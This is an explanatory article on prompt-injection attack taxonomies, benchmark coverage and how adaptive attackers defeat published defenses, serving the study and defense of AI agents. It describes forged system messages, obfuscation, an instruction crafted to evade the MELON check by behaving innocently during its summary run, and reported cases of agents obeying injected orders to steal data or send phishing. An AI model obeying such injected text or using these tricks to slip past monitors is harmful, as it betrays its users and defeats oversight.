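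Researchers commonly evaluate new defenses on the agent benchmarks ASB, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Each covers two to four attack classes, and none has a template that uses scenario framing, such as a planted email claiming that the assistant is now in test mode.

This is probably because the benchmarks' designers varied the tasks and tools much more than the wording. InjecAgent combines 62 attacker cases with 17 user cases to make 1,054 test cases. This works well for testing whether an agent will misuse a bank transfer as readily as a calendar, but it shows little about whether a different phrasing of the attack would succeed.

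AgentDojo covers four classes only because three of its 36 templates count as obfuscation, and AgentDyn reaches the same count because of a single template. Agent benchmarks don't have to be narrow, though. BrowseSafe, which tests agents that operate a web browser, covers five classes.

Only two of the 13 sources, Meta's CyberSecEval and the 20 templates from Greshake and colleagues' 2023 paper on indirect injection, cover all six classes with genuine injections. Agent-SafetyBench has only four injections, all plain instructions. Its other 20 templates are jailbreaks, which make it appear to cover all six classes. Damianakis and Psounis recommend publishing every benchmark's class percentages so that readers can see what it leaves out.

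Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced the labels. It agreed closely with the first author's blind labels when each class was counted separately, but full sets of labels matched less often, with the same classes on 87% of the 300 texts and the same finer techniques on only 56%. The model also tended to apply too many labels, and about one in nine of its obfuscation labels was wrong by the author's standard.

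When the researchers used the human labels to correct the class shares, none of the shares for the 13 benchmarks moved by more than about two percentage points. Obfuscation fell from 5.4% to 4.6%, with a 95% interval of 2.1% to 6.6%. Labeling error of this kind therefore doesn't change the broad pattern. But the only human labeler had helped design the taxonomy, so the check can't show whether other people would apply its classes in the same way.

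### Classes that earlier schemes name

Damianakis and Psounis also checked which of their classes appeared in the 44 earlier schemes they had collected. Their main table shows 29 of these, and only eight have a named category for structural spoofing, fewer than for any other class. MITRE ATLAS names it, but NIST and OWASP do not. The omission is surprising because about three-quarters of the templates sampled from one open competition use structural spoofing.

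A scheme gets full credit only if one of its own categories names the class, so examples don't count. Greshake and colleagues sort injections by delivery, threat and affected party. They have no category for forged role labels, yet 17 of their 20 templates contain structural spoofing. HackAPrompt's list, by contrast, includes obfuscation and refusal suppression (a form of output coercion), two of the rarest classes in the benchmarks.

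Tests can therefore cover attacks that a scheme doesn't name and miss ones that it does. Leaving out a category still makes results harder to interpret. A team using a scheme without structural spoofing could run dozens of forged system messages and have no line in its report showing how the defense handled them. The comparison is also limited because Damianakis and Psounis judged the earlier schemes while arguing that the field needed theirs. They have released the full mapping so that others can check it.

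### Open-source testing tools

Many teams use automated tools that come with their own attacks. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) compared Giskard, CyberSecEval, Microsoft's PyRIT and Garak, a tool associated with Nvidia. They ran about 5,000 prompts from the tools against four models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.

The tools had about 35 partly overlapping attack types, which the researchers merged into five groups to compare them: jailbreaks, gradient-based attacks, attacks that exploit bias, insecure code and conversations over several turns. Garak had the widest range. Only PyRIT conducted an attack over several turns, and only Garak and CyberSecEval tested for insecure code, so a team that relied on a single tool would have left at least one group untested. None of the five groups is specifically for prompt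 injection or service disruption, so the comparison would not show whether a tool failed to test for either.

Scoring was the more serious problem. Brokman and colleagues judged more than a thousand replies by hand and compared their verdicts with those of the tools. In its worst category, Garak had a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. Garak mostly looks for particular strings in a reply, while PyRIT and Giskard rely more on a second language model as judge and were more reliable. A tool can therefore test a category, break the model and still report that the defense held. All four tools were under active development in late 2024, so these figures may not apply to current versions. The distinction between running an attack and recognizing its success still applies to any coverage figure.

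### Who wrote the lists, and what is easy to test

A benchmark can be narrow for good reasons. HarmBench is designed to compare jailbreaks, and filling it with denial-of-service attacks would make it less useful for that purpose. A small, fixed set of injections also makes it easier to compare two defenses fairly. But developers are mistaken if they treat a score on one such benchmark as a measure of resistance to prompt injection in general. Deliberate focus also can't explain why six benchmarks together leave out two whole areas of the grid.

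These gaps exist partly because some attacks are hard to measure. Nine of the 18 empty cells involve service disruption, model internals or both. To test service disruption, a benchmark has to record tokens, delays and cost and specify how many requests the attacker can send, which none of the six benchmarks does.

The explanation is weaker for tests of model internals. Iyer and colleagues point out that these tests need access to a model's internals, which prompt-based benchmarks can't provide. But HarmBench already runs GCG, which uses a model's gradients, so running it must have required that kind of access to some models.

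Testing the other nine empty cells would need no special equipment. Obfuscation is an especially clear case, because a short script could put every AgentDojo template into cipher. The most likely cause of this gap is that people who build agent benchmarks tend to start from published attacks on agents, and few of those were in cipher. The grid lists 125 ways to get around safety training through obfuscation but only two ways to hijack a system with it.

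The evidence that defenders write narrower lists is weak. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, built the defense-based grid that exposed these gaps. One of the two sources that cover all six PIAtlas classes comes from Meta, which builds both models and defenses. A security vendor has a commercial reason to show that public tests miss threats, but anyone can check the empty cells against the benchmarks' documentation. One audit covers six benchmarks and the other covers 13, too few to separate the effect of authorship from the effects of age and purpose.

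The grid is also only partly a defender's list. Its columns come from defense layers, but Iyer and colleagues based its rows on STRIDE, a general checklist of security threats that includes denial of service. The service-disruption row, which no benchmark covers, came from that checklist. A grid built only from the parts of an AI defense might not have had that row.

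## How an incomplete list changes a robustness score

How much an incomplete attack list distorts a robustness score depends on how the model would have performed against the missing attacks, how the tester combines the category results into one number, and how many tests each category gets.

In an invented example, a red team sends the email assistant three kinds of planted email in the same set of scenarios, writing the best email it can of each kind. Plain commands succeed in 2% of the scenarios, commands with a false excuse in 10%, and forged system messages in 40%.

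### Leaving out the weakest class

*AutoPI* treats robustness as a worst-case property, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a model survives the best attack from class c. For the assistant, R_c is 98% for plain commands, 90% for false excuses and 60% for forged messages, so the worst case is 60%. If C is the full set of classes and S is the set that a team tests, then

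min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C.

The inequality holds because every class in S is also in C, so the lowest value in C can't be higher than the lowest value in S. A team with no category for forged messages would report a worst case of 90%, which is 30 points too high. Adding a category can only lower the reported worst case or leave it unchanged.

That shows the direction of the error but not its size, which depends on which classes are missing. Leaving out plain commands wouldn't change this team's score, because they aren't the weakest class. So nobody can convert the 25% or 80% coverage from the grid audit into an error in a robustness score.

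Even the minimum over the full list overstates the model's robustness a little, because a real attacker can switch classes between scenarios. If the three kinds of email succeed in entirely different scenarios, an attacker with all three succeeds in 52% of scenarios, and the assistant resists in only 48%. *AutoPI* found a modest effect of this kind when it ran two search strategies against Alibaba's model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo. One strategy succeeded in 67.0% of the scenarios and the other in 42.9%, but together they succeeded in 70.6%.

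Google DeepMind's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash suggest how large the error can be. In a set of tool-use scenarios, the model faced an adaptive attacker, which revises its attacks in response to the target. After 150 attempts, the attacker had failed in 60% of the scenarios. When it had to use turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, it failed in only 36%. *AutoPI* takes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

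The general attacker was presumably free to try turn injection too, so this isn't a clear case of omission. With a perfect search, extra freedom can't make an attacker less successful, so its search must have missed attacks that were within its reach. Anyone relying on the 60% would still have overrated the model by at least 24 points. The 36% may also be too high, since turn injection need not be the model's weakest point. *AutoPI* calls worst-class survival "an illustration" and uses coverage as its practical measure.

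Other models also seem to be vulnerable to forged sources. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) reports injection success rates of 98.5% to 100% on five of six recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, and 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every task in the testbed ends in a single tool call, such as setting a thermostat, and the attacker's call always differs from the user's, so success is unambiguous. The rates may be lower for agents with longer tasks and more safeguards. Still, Damianakis and Psounis found that earlier schemes list structural spoofing less often than any other class, so a team working from one of them could easily leave it out.

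### The mix of tests

Most benchmarks report an average instead of a worst case. If w_c is the share of tests in class c, and a_c is the attack success rate (ASR) per test in that class, the overall ASR is the sum of w_c × a_c. The table applies two mixes of test classes to the email assistant, which behaves identically in both.

| Kind of email | ASR in class | Share of benchmark | Points added | Share of attackers' emails | Points added |
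|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 2% | 70% | 1.4 | 10% | 0.2 |
| False excuse | 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 45% | 4.5 |
| Forged system message | 40% | 5% | 2.0 | 45% | 18.0 |
| Overall ASR | | | 5.9% | | 22.7% |

Attackers would succeed at nearly four times the benchmark's ASR, even though the benchmark includes every class they use. Omitting a class is the extreme case of underweighting it, with a weight of zero. If the benchmark omitted forged messages and scaled up the other two weights to compensate, its ASR would be 4.1%.

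The mix of attacks also affects which weakness looks most worth fixing. On the benchmark, stopping every false excuse would lower the ASR by 2.5 points and stopping every forged message would lower it by 2.0, so a developer who followed the benchmark would fix false excuses first. Against the attackers, however, stopping forged messages would lower the ASR by 18 points, four times as much as stopping false excuses.

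Rankings can reverse too. Suppose a rival assistant gives in to 6% of plain commands, 12% of false excuses and 10% of forged messages. It does worse on the benchmark, with an ASR of 7.7%, but attackers would succeed against it only 10.5% of the time.

Tests of real defenses with ASPIRE, a red-teaming system that *AutoPI* cites, had a similar result. ASPIRE counts each combination of consequence, method and environment as one vulnerability, however often attacks exploit it. Of three injection defenses, PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate most, but MELON removed more vulnerabilities (18.8%, against 12.5% for PI-Guard). None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

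A benchmark's mix of attacks matters more when some attacks succeed more often than others, which is often the case. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) found that failures from single prompts were concentrated in a few procedures, led by ones it calls Imposter AI, Soft Paraphrase and System Prompts. Cisco sees this as good news for developers, who can fix those first. But a tester could also raise or lower a model's average score considerably by changing how many prompts use those procedures.

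Nobody knows the true attacker weights, and they won't stay fixed. Attackers who notice that forged messages work will send more of them, which pushes the average success rate toward 40%. An attacker who sends one email of each kind would succeed in 47% of scenarios if the outcomes were independent (1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.60). For attackers who learn, the worst case is therefore a better guide than an average with fixed weights, which suits attackers who don't.

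Finally, a high ASR can come from an attacker that uses a narrow range of techniques. The two *AutoPI* strategies each had up to 529 attempts per scenario. The one that broke 67.0% of scenarios reworked a strong existing template. Its successful attacks used 20 of the 34 PIAtlas techniques, and 99% of those attacks kept a technique from the original template. All 20 techniques had appeared by the hundredth attempt. The other strategy, which swept through the whole taxonomy, broke fewer scenarios but succeeded with 31 techniques. It stopped at the first success in each scenario, so 31 may be an undercount. The 67.0% is the better measure of how often the model can fail, but the sweep gives a developer a longer list of weaknesses to fix.

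### Dividing up a limited number of tests

Red teams also use categories to decide how to divide their tests. Long before language models, software testers did the same with partition testing, in which they sorted the possible inputs into categories and tried some from each. In 1991, Elaine Weyuker and Bingchiang Jeng showed that partition testing can work better or worse than picking inputs at random, depending on where the failures are.

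Suppose a program has 1,000 possible inputs and fails on 90 of them. Ten tests picked at random, with repeats allowed, find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.91^10, or 61%. Now suppose 100 of the inputs are in one category and 900 in another, and each category gets five random tests. If all 90 failures are in the large category, a tenth of its inputs fail. The five tests there find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, and the other five can't find any. If all 90 failures are in the small category, nine-tenths of its inputs fail, and the five tests there are almost certain to find one.

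| Location of the 90 failures | Ten random tests | Five tests in each category | One test in the small category, nine in the large |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the large category | 61% | 41% | 61% |
| Spread evenly over all inputs | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| All in the small category | 61% | Nearly 100% | 90% |

Sorting inputs into categories helps testers find failures when the failures are concentrated in some categories and those categories get enough tests. If every category has the same failure rate, sorting doesn't help. Dividing the tests in proportion to category size is the cautious choice because it never does worse than random testing, but it gives up some of the advantage of a good guess about where the failures are.

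Categories in an attack taxonomy can differ greatly in size. With five tests per cell in the grid of Iyer and colleagues, a team would leave untried at least 120 of the 125 ways to get past safety training through obfuscation. Splitting tests evenly can still make sense when a team wants to learn something about every category, because the percentages in the table measure only the chance of finding at least one failure anywhere.

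The analysis also helps explain the Gemini result. Turn injection apparently had a high concentration of failures, so an attacker restricted to that category did better than an unrestricted one.

Unlike the program's two categories, which contain all 1,000 inputs, an attack taxonomy isn't guaranteed to contain every possible attack. If the failures are in a region that no category includes, a team that works only from the list can't find them, however many tests it runs. Random testing would eventually reach that region, but it isn't a practical replacement because nearly all random strings of tokens are gibberish. Red teams can instead let some people or programs search without the list.

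### When two success rates are comparable

Suppose two teams test different models and report ASRs of 5% and 20%. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means each ASR accurately measures its probability. They draw an analogy to a medical trial, where more patients surviving two years on a new treatment than three years on the old one would not show that the new treatment is better.

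They argue that jailbreak research has made much the same mistake. Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 89% for their method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG on the same LLaMA 2 model. For each harmful request, Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses under 49 settings and kept the most promising one, while GCG got one response from its final prompt. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries have a 98% chance of at least one success. The reported gap therefore doesn't establish which method is better.

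Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small LLaMA 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% on that model for the most successful of 17 jailbreaks, also counting a request as successful if any of about 50 tries worked. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a clever jailbreak should have to beat repetition by more than five percentage points.

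Judges cause trouble even when both systems take the same test. If α is the true chance of success, a judge that recognizes a share T of real successes and wrongly counts a share F of failures will report an average ASR of

T × α + F × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have an α of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The reported ASR is 60% on one system, where T is 90% and F is 30%, but 46% on the other, where T is 76% and F is 16%. The judge's overall accuracy does not show this difference, so they recommend reporting judge errors separately for each system and attack method.

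The test requests may also fail to match the harm they are supposed to represent. Chu and colleagues drew theirs from companies' usage policies, with ten for each banned category. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten for political activities and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A high "success" rate in that category is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

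An attack taxonomy affects both conditions. ASRs from different mixes of classes estimate different probabilities, so they aren't comparable even if every attack's outcome is judged correctly. Using the same test for both systems removes that problem, but the test may still be a poor measure of resistance to injections in general. For example, the two invented email assistants were tested on the same benchmark, but the one with the better score was easier to attack.

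The choice of attacker can also favor one system. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the red-teaming company Gray Swan tested the Beam model with Shade, an automated attacker, at points in 85 recorded agent runs where an outsider could plausibly plant text. The report advises caution in comparing models because Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models. Shade may have learned weaknesses particular to Claude, which would make other models look more robust than they are.

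An agent may fail at the attacker's task because the task is too hard for it, so a low attack success rate (ASR) needs a further check. *AutoPI* gave the target each injected task directly, as if its user had asked, to see how many it could complete. Differences between low rates can also come from very few cases. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, *AutoPI* reports an ASR 20% to 50% higher than those of three other attackers. The 20% difference is six successes compared with five in 97 scenarios, and the 50% difference is six compared with four in 57.

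### Claims that survive an incomplete list

A confirmed failure, such as a forged message making the assistant send out the meeting notes, is still a failure even if the list of attacks was incomplete. Chouldechova and colleagues say that their argument doesn't apply to red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" and doesn't try to produce a number. Someone still has to verify that the failure was real, and a single success in 392 tries is little evidence of how often the attack would work. But a developer can start fixing the failure without knowing how often it occurs or which attacks the list is missing.

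An incomplete list can also support comparisons on the attacks it includes. If a new version of the assistant resists forged messages that fooled the old one, under the same conditions and with enough tests, then it has improved against those messages. This result doesn't establish that it has improved against prompt injection in general.

Generalizing from an absence of failures to untested attacks is much harder. *AutoPI* took an attack template that works well on AgentDojo and reused it, unchanged, on the 41 scenarios of another benchmark, IPI Arena, where it broke none. If the scenarios are a random sample, we can be 95% confident that the template's true success rate on such scenarios is below about 7%. That limit doesn't apply to other wordings, and the sweep through the taxonomy broke 14 of the same 41 scenarios, or 34%.

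Clean results are also becoming less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness evaluations, which is partly why OpenAI trained a stronger automated attacker. A near-zero ASR on an old test could mean that the model is very robust, or only that its developers have dealt with those particular attacks.

A negative result is most useful when testers report which attack classes and techniques they tried, how many attempts each got, and how freely the attacker could adapt. Readers can then see what the model withstood, but any claim about untested attacks needs a separate estimate of how many the testers haven't seen.

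## How defenses and trained models fare against unlisted attacks

Researchers working on image classifiers met the problem of untested attacks well before language models were widely used. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier mislabel them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such inputs. Anish Athalye and colleagues broke further defenses in 2018, as did Florian Tramèr and colleagues in 2020. These defenses had passed their creators' own tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that defenses published at leading conferences regularly fell to variants of simple, known attacks.

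Researchers can test image classifiers with an algorithm that follows the classifier's gradients, takes little compute, and finds adversarial examples more reliably than any human. No comparable algorithm exists for language models. GCG takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step, to tune a string of only 20 tokens, and expert humans routinely beat automated attacks. Because strong attacks take so much compute or expert effort, researchers have mostly tested their defenses against fixed sets of old attack prompts or generic attack programs with small budgets.

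### Twelve defenses and their new attackers

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defenses. Three of these change the prompt: Spotlighting marks outside data to distinguish it from trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside data, and RPO adds a protective prompt tuned against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate text filters.

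The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the outside text probably caused the call.

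Most of the twelve had reported success rates near zero for attackers. MetaSecAlign's authors, for example, reported 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues picked whichever of four attackers they thought most likely to beat each defense:

- A gradient attack, which they used only against RPO.
- An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, which proposed a text, saw the defended system's response and a score, and tried again, five times per session.
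- A search in which one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another graded the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- More than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

The trained attacker succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, on 100% against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model do a different task from the one assigned, and the model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as an undefended model would have achieved. The search succeeded against MetaSecAlign in 96% of scenarios.

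Nasr and colleagues also ran tests without the defense for those defenses that can be added to any model. The table gives the share of AgentDojo scenarios in which the attack worked. The query column gives the median number of queries before the first success, excluding scenarios where the search failed.

| Defense added | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Queries needed on Gemini | User tasks Gemini completes | GPT-5 Mini, search |
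|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a useless defense added to that model could have received a perfect score on the standard test.

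The results are strong evidence that none of these defenses is robust, but they don't show that all of them are useless. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defenses offer no improvement over the undefended model. That fits the Gemini figures, but Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop may be chance, since the search's results vary a lot from run to run, and Nasr and colleagues expect a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. PIGuard also helped on both models, but with it Gemini completed barely half as many of its users' tasks.

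### The agent-hijacking exercise

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran a similar test on an agent that used Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. The model was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks and much better than the version before it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports the results of new attacks that red teamers from the institute and its British counterpart wrote for this model.

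Researchers developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which simulate travel booking, banking and Slack, although they weren't written for those settings.

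CAISI also found that AgentDojo had no tasks in which the attacker tried to run a program on the user's computer, steal data in bulk or send personalized phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting. When CAISI added all three, the agent frequently complied. Better wording, which led to the jump to 81%, would not have revealed these failures because none of the original tasks tested for them.

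In another experiment, CAISI changed only the number of tries. Across five injected tasks, ranging from a harmless email to a ransom scheme, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average on a single try, and 80% of the time when each was tried 25 times. If every attack had a 57% chance on each independent try, nearly all would have succeeded within 25 tries. About a fifth still failed, so some attacks must have had very little chance of working on any given try.

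### New kinds of attack, or more effort

Suppose a company tests its email assistant against ten plain commands and the assistant resists them all, but a stranger's attack later succeeds. The stranger may have forged a system message, a kind of attack the company never listed. Or the stranger may have rewritten a plain command 200 times until one version worked, or sent the same email again and again. A drop from near-perfect resistance to near-total failure looks the same in all three cases, but the company needs a new category in the first, more tests in an existing category in the second, and a count of repeated attempts in the third.

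*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It takes the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each defense, then averages the results across defenses. It changes more variables at once than the other comparisons do.

| Comparison | Attack success | What changed |
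|---|---|---|
| CAISI: best existing attack, then best new attack | 11% to 81% | Wording, and the work that went into it |
| CAISI: one try, then 25 | 57% to 80% | Number of tries |
| Nasr and colleagues: fixed template, then search, on undefended Gemini | 30% to 100% | Wording, feedback, number of tries |
| Nasr and colleagues: search against MELON on Llama 3.3, without and then with knowledge of the defense | 76% to 95% | What the attacker knew |
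| He and colleagues: fixed attacks, then adaptive attacks | 21.7% to 41.8% | Wording, feedback, number of tries, test cases |

He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases. Because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, they tested those on only 40 cases, selected from vulnerable ones. Some of the 20-point rise could therefore come from the selection.

CAISI's repetition experiment is the only one of the five that isolates persistence, and it shows that persistence alone can add more than 20 points. Luck on particular tasks can't explain the rise from 11% to 81% in the red-teaming exercise, because the red teamers tested on tasks they hadn't used. But CAISI doesn't describe the new attacks, so it's unclear whether they belonged to new categories or were better examples of old ones.

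Nasr and colleagues' search tried encodings, foreign languages, odd file formats, fake system logs and false claims that the task was already complete. "At a glance", they noticed no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet. For the prompting defenses, they also saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defense and without it. These observations suggest that most of the defenses' collapse came from adapting known kinds of attack. But the observations are informal, and nobody checked them by labeling the successful attacks against a taxonomy.

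The search generated eight candidates per round, and half of its successes on undefended Gemini came within 13 queries. Spotlighting raised that number only to 14. The extra effort was therefore often just a couple of rounds of rewriting, and the attack in the fixed test seems to have failed more because of the wording of its single sentence than because the attacker was weak.

The search's attacks on MELON are the best candidates for something new. Even without information about the defense, the search broke it in 76% of scenarios by finding texts that happened to trigger the harmful action in only one of the two runs. When given information about how MELON worked, the search quickly found an instruction telling the agent to behave innocently if its task was to summarize. That trick makes sense only against a defense that runs a summary as a check, so a taxonomy written before MELON existed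 would have had little reason to list it. Somebody who knows the defense well would think of it at once, which gives defenders an advantage in writing the list in this case.

An attack can be well known to researchers and still be missing from a particular company's test plan. The trained attacker beat StruQ and the other training-based defenses mostly by imitating system messages. Researchers have long known about forged system messages, but most of the schemes that Damianakis and Psounis tabulated have no category for them. For a company that leaves such an attack out of its tests, the practical effect is the same as if the attack were new, although the company could have learned about it from existing research.

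On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This gap may partly reflect unequal effort rather than human ingenuity, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search got one run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it.

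Success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked in a challenge with no defense, and 23.8% worked in a challenge with PromptGuard switched on. The two challenges probably drew different mixtures of experts, beginners, and people who resubmitted a winning text with a few words cut because the prizes rewarded brevity. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to fool.

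A cleaner experiment would give two attackers the same number of queries, limiting one to the kinds of attack on the defender's list and the other to kinds missing from it. If the first attacker did just as well as the second, the list would be adequate and the tests within it too weak. The closest existing comparison is in Google's report on Gemini, where an attacker limited to one technique beat an unrestricted one, but it did not start from a defender's list.

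### Training on too few kinds of attack

Defenders reuse successful attacks as training data, so a model can remain vulnerable to attacks their list omits. In early work on image classifiers, training against a fixed set of precomputed alterations made the classifiers resist those alterations and little else. According to Nasr and colleagues, generating new attacks throughout training did help, but only made models robust within the space of attacks that the training searched.

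He and colleagues looked for the same problem in prompt injection. To a training set of fixed attacks, they added new ones from RL-Hammer, an attacking model rewarded for each successful injection. An attacker rewarded only for success tends to find one formula and repeat it with small changes, and RL-Hammer's attacks clustered around two of AgentDojo's templates. Training on this set made Qwen3-4B more resistant to the attacks in it, but the success rate of a held-out family of attacks from InjecAgent rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

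*AutoPI* cites this result as evidence that narrow training leaves a model exposed. The paper's other figures are less discouraging than this one, which is easy to read as showing that such training backfires.

| Measure on Qwen3-4B | Before training | After training | After training that includes reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of fixed attacks left out of training (average) | 33.3% | 19.6% | 4.19% |
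| Success of adaptive genetic search | 57.5% | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 44.5% | 40.8% | 51.2% |
| User tasks completed with no attack | 61.9% | 49.5% | 54.6% |

On average, the narrow training protected against unseen attacks, but attacks from the InjecAgent family succeeded slightly more often. If both rates come from the 420 cases that He and colleagues used for fixed attacks, the rise amounts to 21 more successful attacks, which a single training run could produce by chance. The comparison is also with an untrained model, so it can't show that the clustering caused the rise. Training on a more varied set of the same size might have raised the rate too. A better-supported criticism is that the model lost a fifth of its ability to do ordinary work, while an adaptive attacker still got through in 40% of cases.

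A different kind of gap appeared during the development of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic trained the model to recognize injections in tool results, such as the contents of an email the assistant opens. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, as described in *AutoPI*, early versions then became more likely to obey a stranger's instructions in text the user had pasted. In the planted-email example, the assistant would ignore the stranger's order when it read the email in the inbox, but might obey it if the employee pasted the email into the chat and asked for a summary.

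One plausible explanation is that the model learned to judge text by the channel it arrives through instead of by who wrote it. Outside text usually arrives through tools and real requests usually come from the user, so a model can do well in training by distrusting tool output and trusting user messages. That rule fails when a user pastes in text written by a stranger, because the text arrives in a user message.

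No list of attack wordings would have revealed this gap, because the injected sentence can be identical in a tool result and in pasted text. PIAtlas deliberately does not classify attacks by delivery channel, so a red team could cover all six of its classes through tool results without ever testing pasted text. A taxonomy organized by delivery channel would have revealed the gap with one extra row for pasted text.

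The released model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation that Anthropic reports, but according to the system card's summary, it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, lists the handling of pasted text in user messages among the behaviors that differ from Opus 5 and need attention, so the gap probably had not closed completely by release. Anthropic found the gap and told developers about it, which a lab that tested only tool results could not have done.

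### Why a good list may protect beyond itself

Dabas and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026) that new jailbreaks largely reuse and recombine skills from earlier ones, such as inventing a fictional setting or disguising a word. If so, a defender with a good list of skills would be partly prepared for attacks that nobody has yet written. According to *AutoPI*, the main training result in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* was that robustness to unseen jailbreaks improved as the training data covered more skills, even when the amount of data stayed the same. Holding the amount fixed separates the effect of variety from that of volume, which the before-and-after comparison by He and colleagues can't do.

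The method behind this work is dictionary learning. He and colleagues adapted it to prompt injection, and their version works as follows. A language model describes the strategy behind each attack in a sentence or two, and a second program turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the columns of X are those vectors, the method looks for a small dictionary V of basic strategies and a table of weights A that minimize

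½‖X − VA‖² + α × (the sum of the absolute weights in A).

The first term is large when combinations of the basic strategies fail to reproduce the attacks, and the second is large when each attack needs many strategies. The result is a short list of basic strategies. A new attack counts as explained if a few of them account for it and a language model classifies their descriptions as matching.

He and colleagues used this score to give an attacking model extra reward for attacks that the current dictionary explained poorly. They trained a fresh defender on each batch of attacks and tested it on an unseen family called ChatInject. With the extra reward, the attacks moved away from familiar strategies and ChatInject's success rate fell from 50% to 20% over five batches. Without it, the attacks became more familiar and the success rate rose from 20% to 25%. These trends support the argument for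 variety, but the absolute success rates hardly do, because the defender trained on the first batch without the reward already matched the best one trained with it.

Other findings fit the idea that attackers recombine old skills. Nasr and colleagues found no completely new strategy in their search results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later public competition, with more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models, in which some families of attack worked across many models and situations. Attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to beat the weaker ones too, as one would expect if the models share a limited set of weaknesses.

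It is less clear how much this should reassure a defender. Explaining an attack after seeing it is easier than resisting it beforehand. PIAtlas has 34 techniques, which gives 561 possible pairs and 5,984 sets of three, and the typical hand-written injection that Damianakis and Psounis collected uses three. A team that tests each technique alone has tested none of those combinations. The training result also concerns jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. In prompt injection, the same words can succeed or fail depending on where they appear, as with Opus 5.5, and a dictionary of rhetorical skills would not record whether they appear in an inbox or a chat window. *AutoPI* also cites evidence from HarmBench that adversarial training protects least against attacks unlike those used in training. That is compatible with the result from Dabas and colleagues if "unlike" means made of unlisted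 skills, but then the protection is still roughly limited to attacks made of listed skills.

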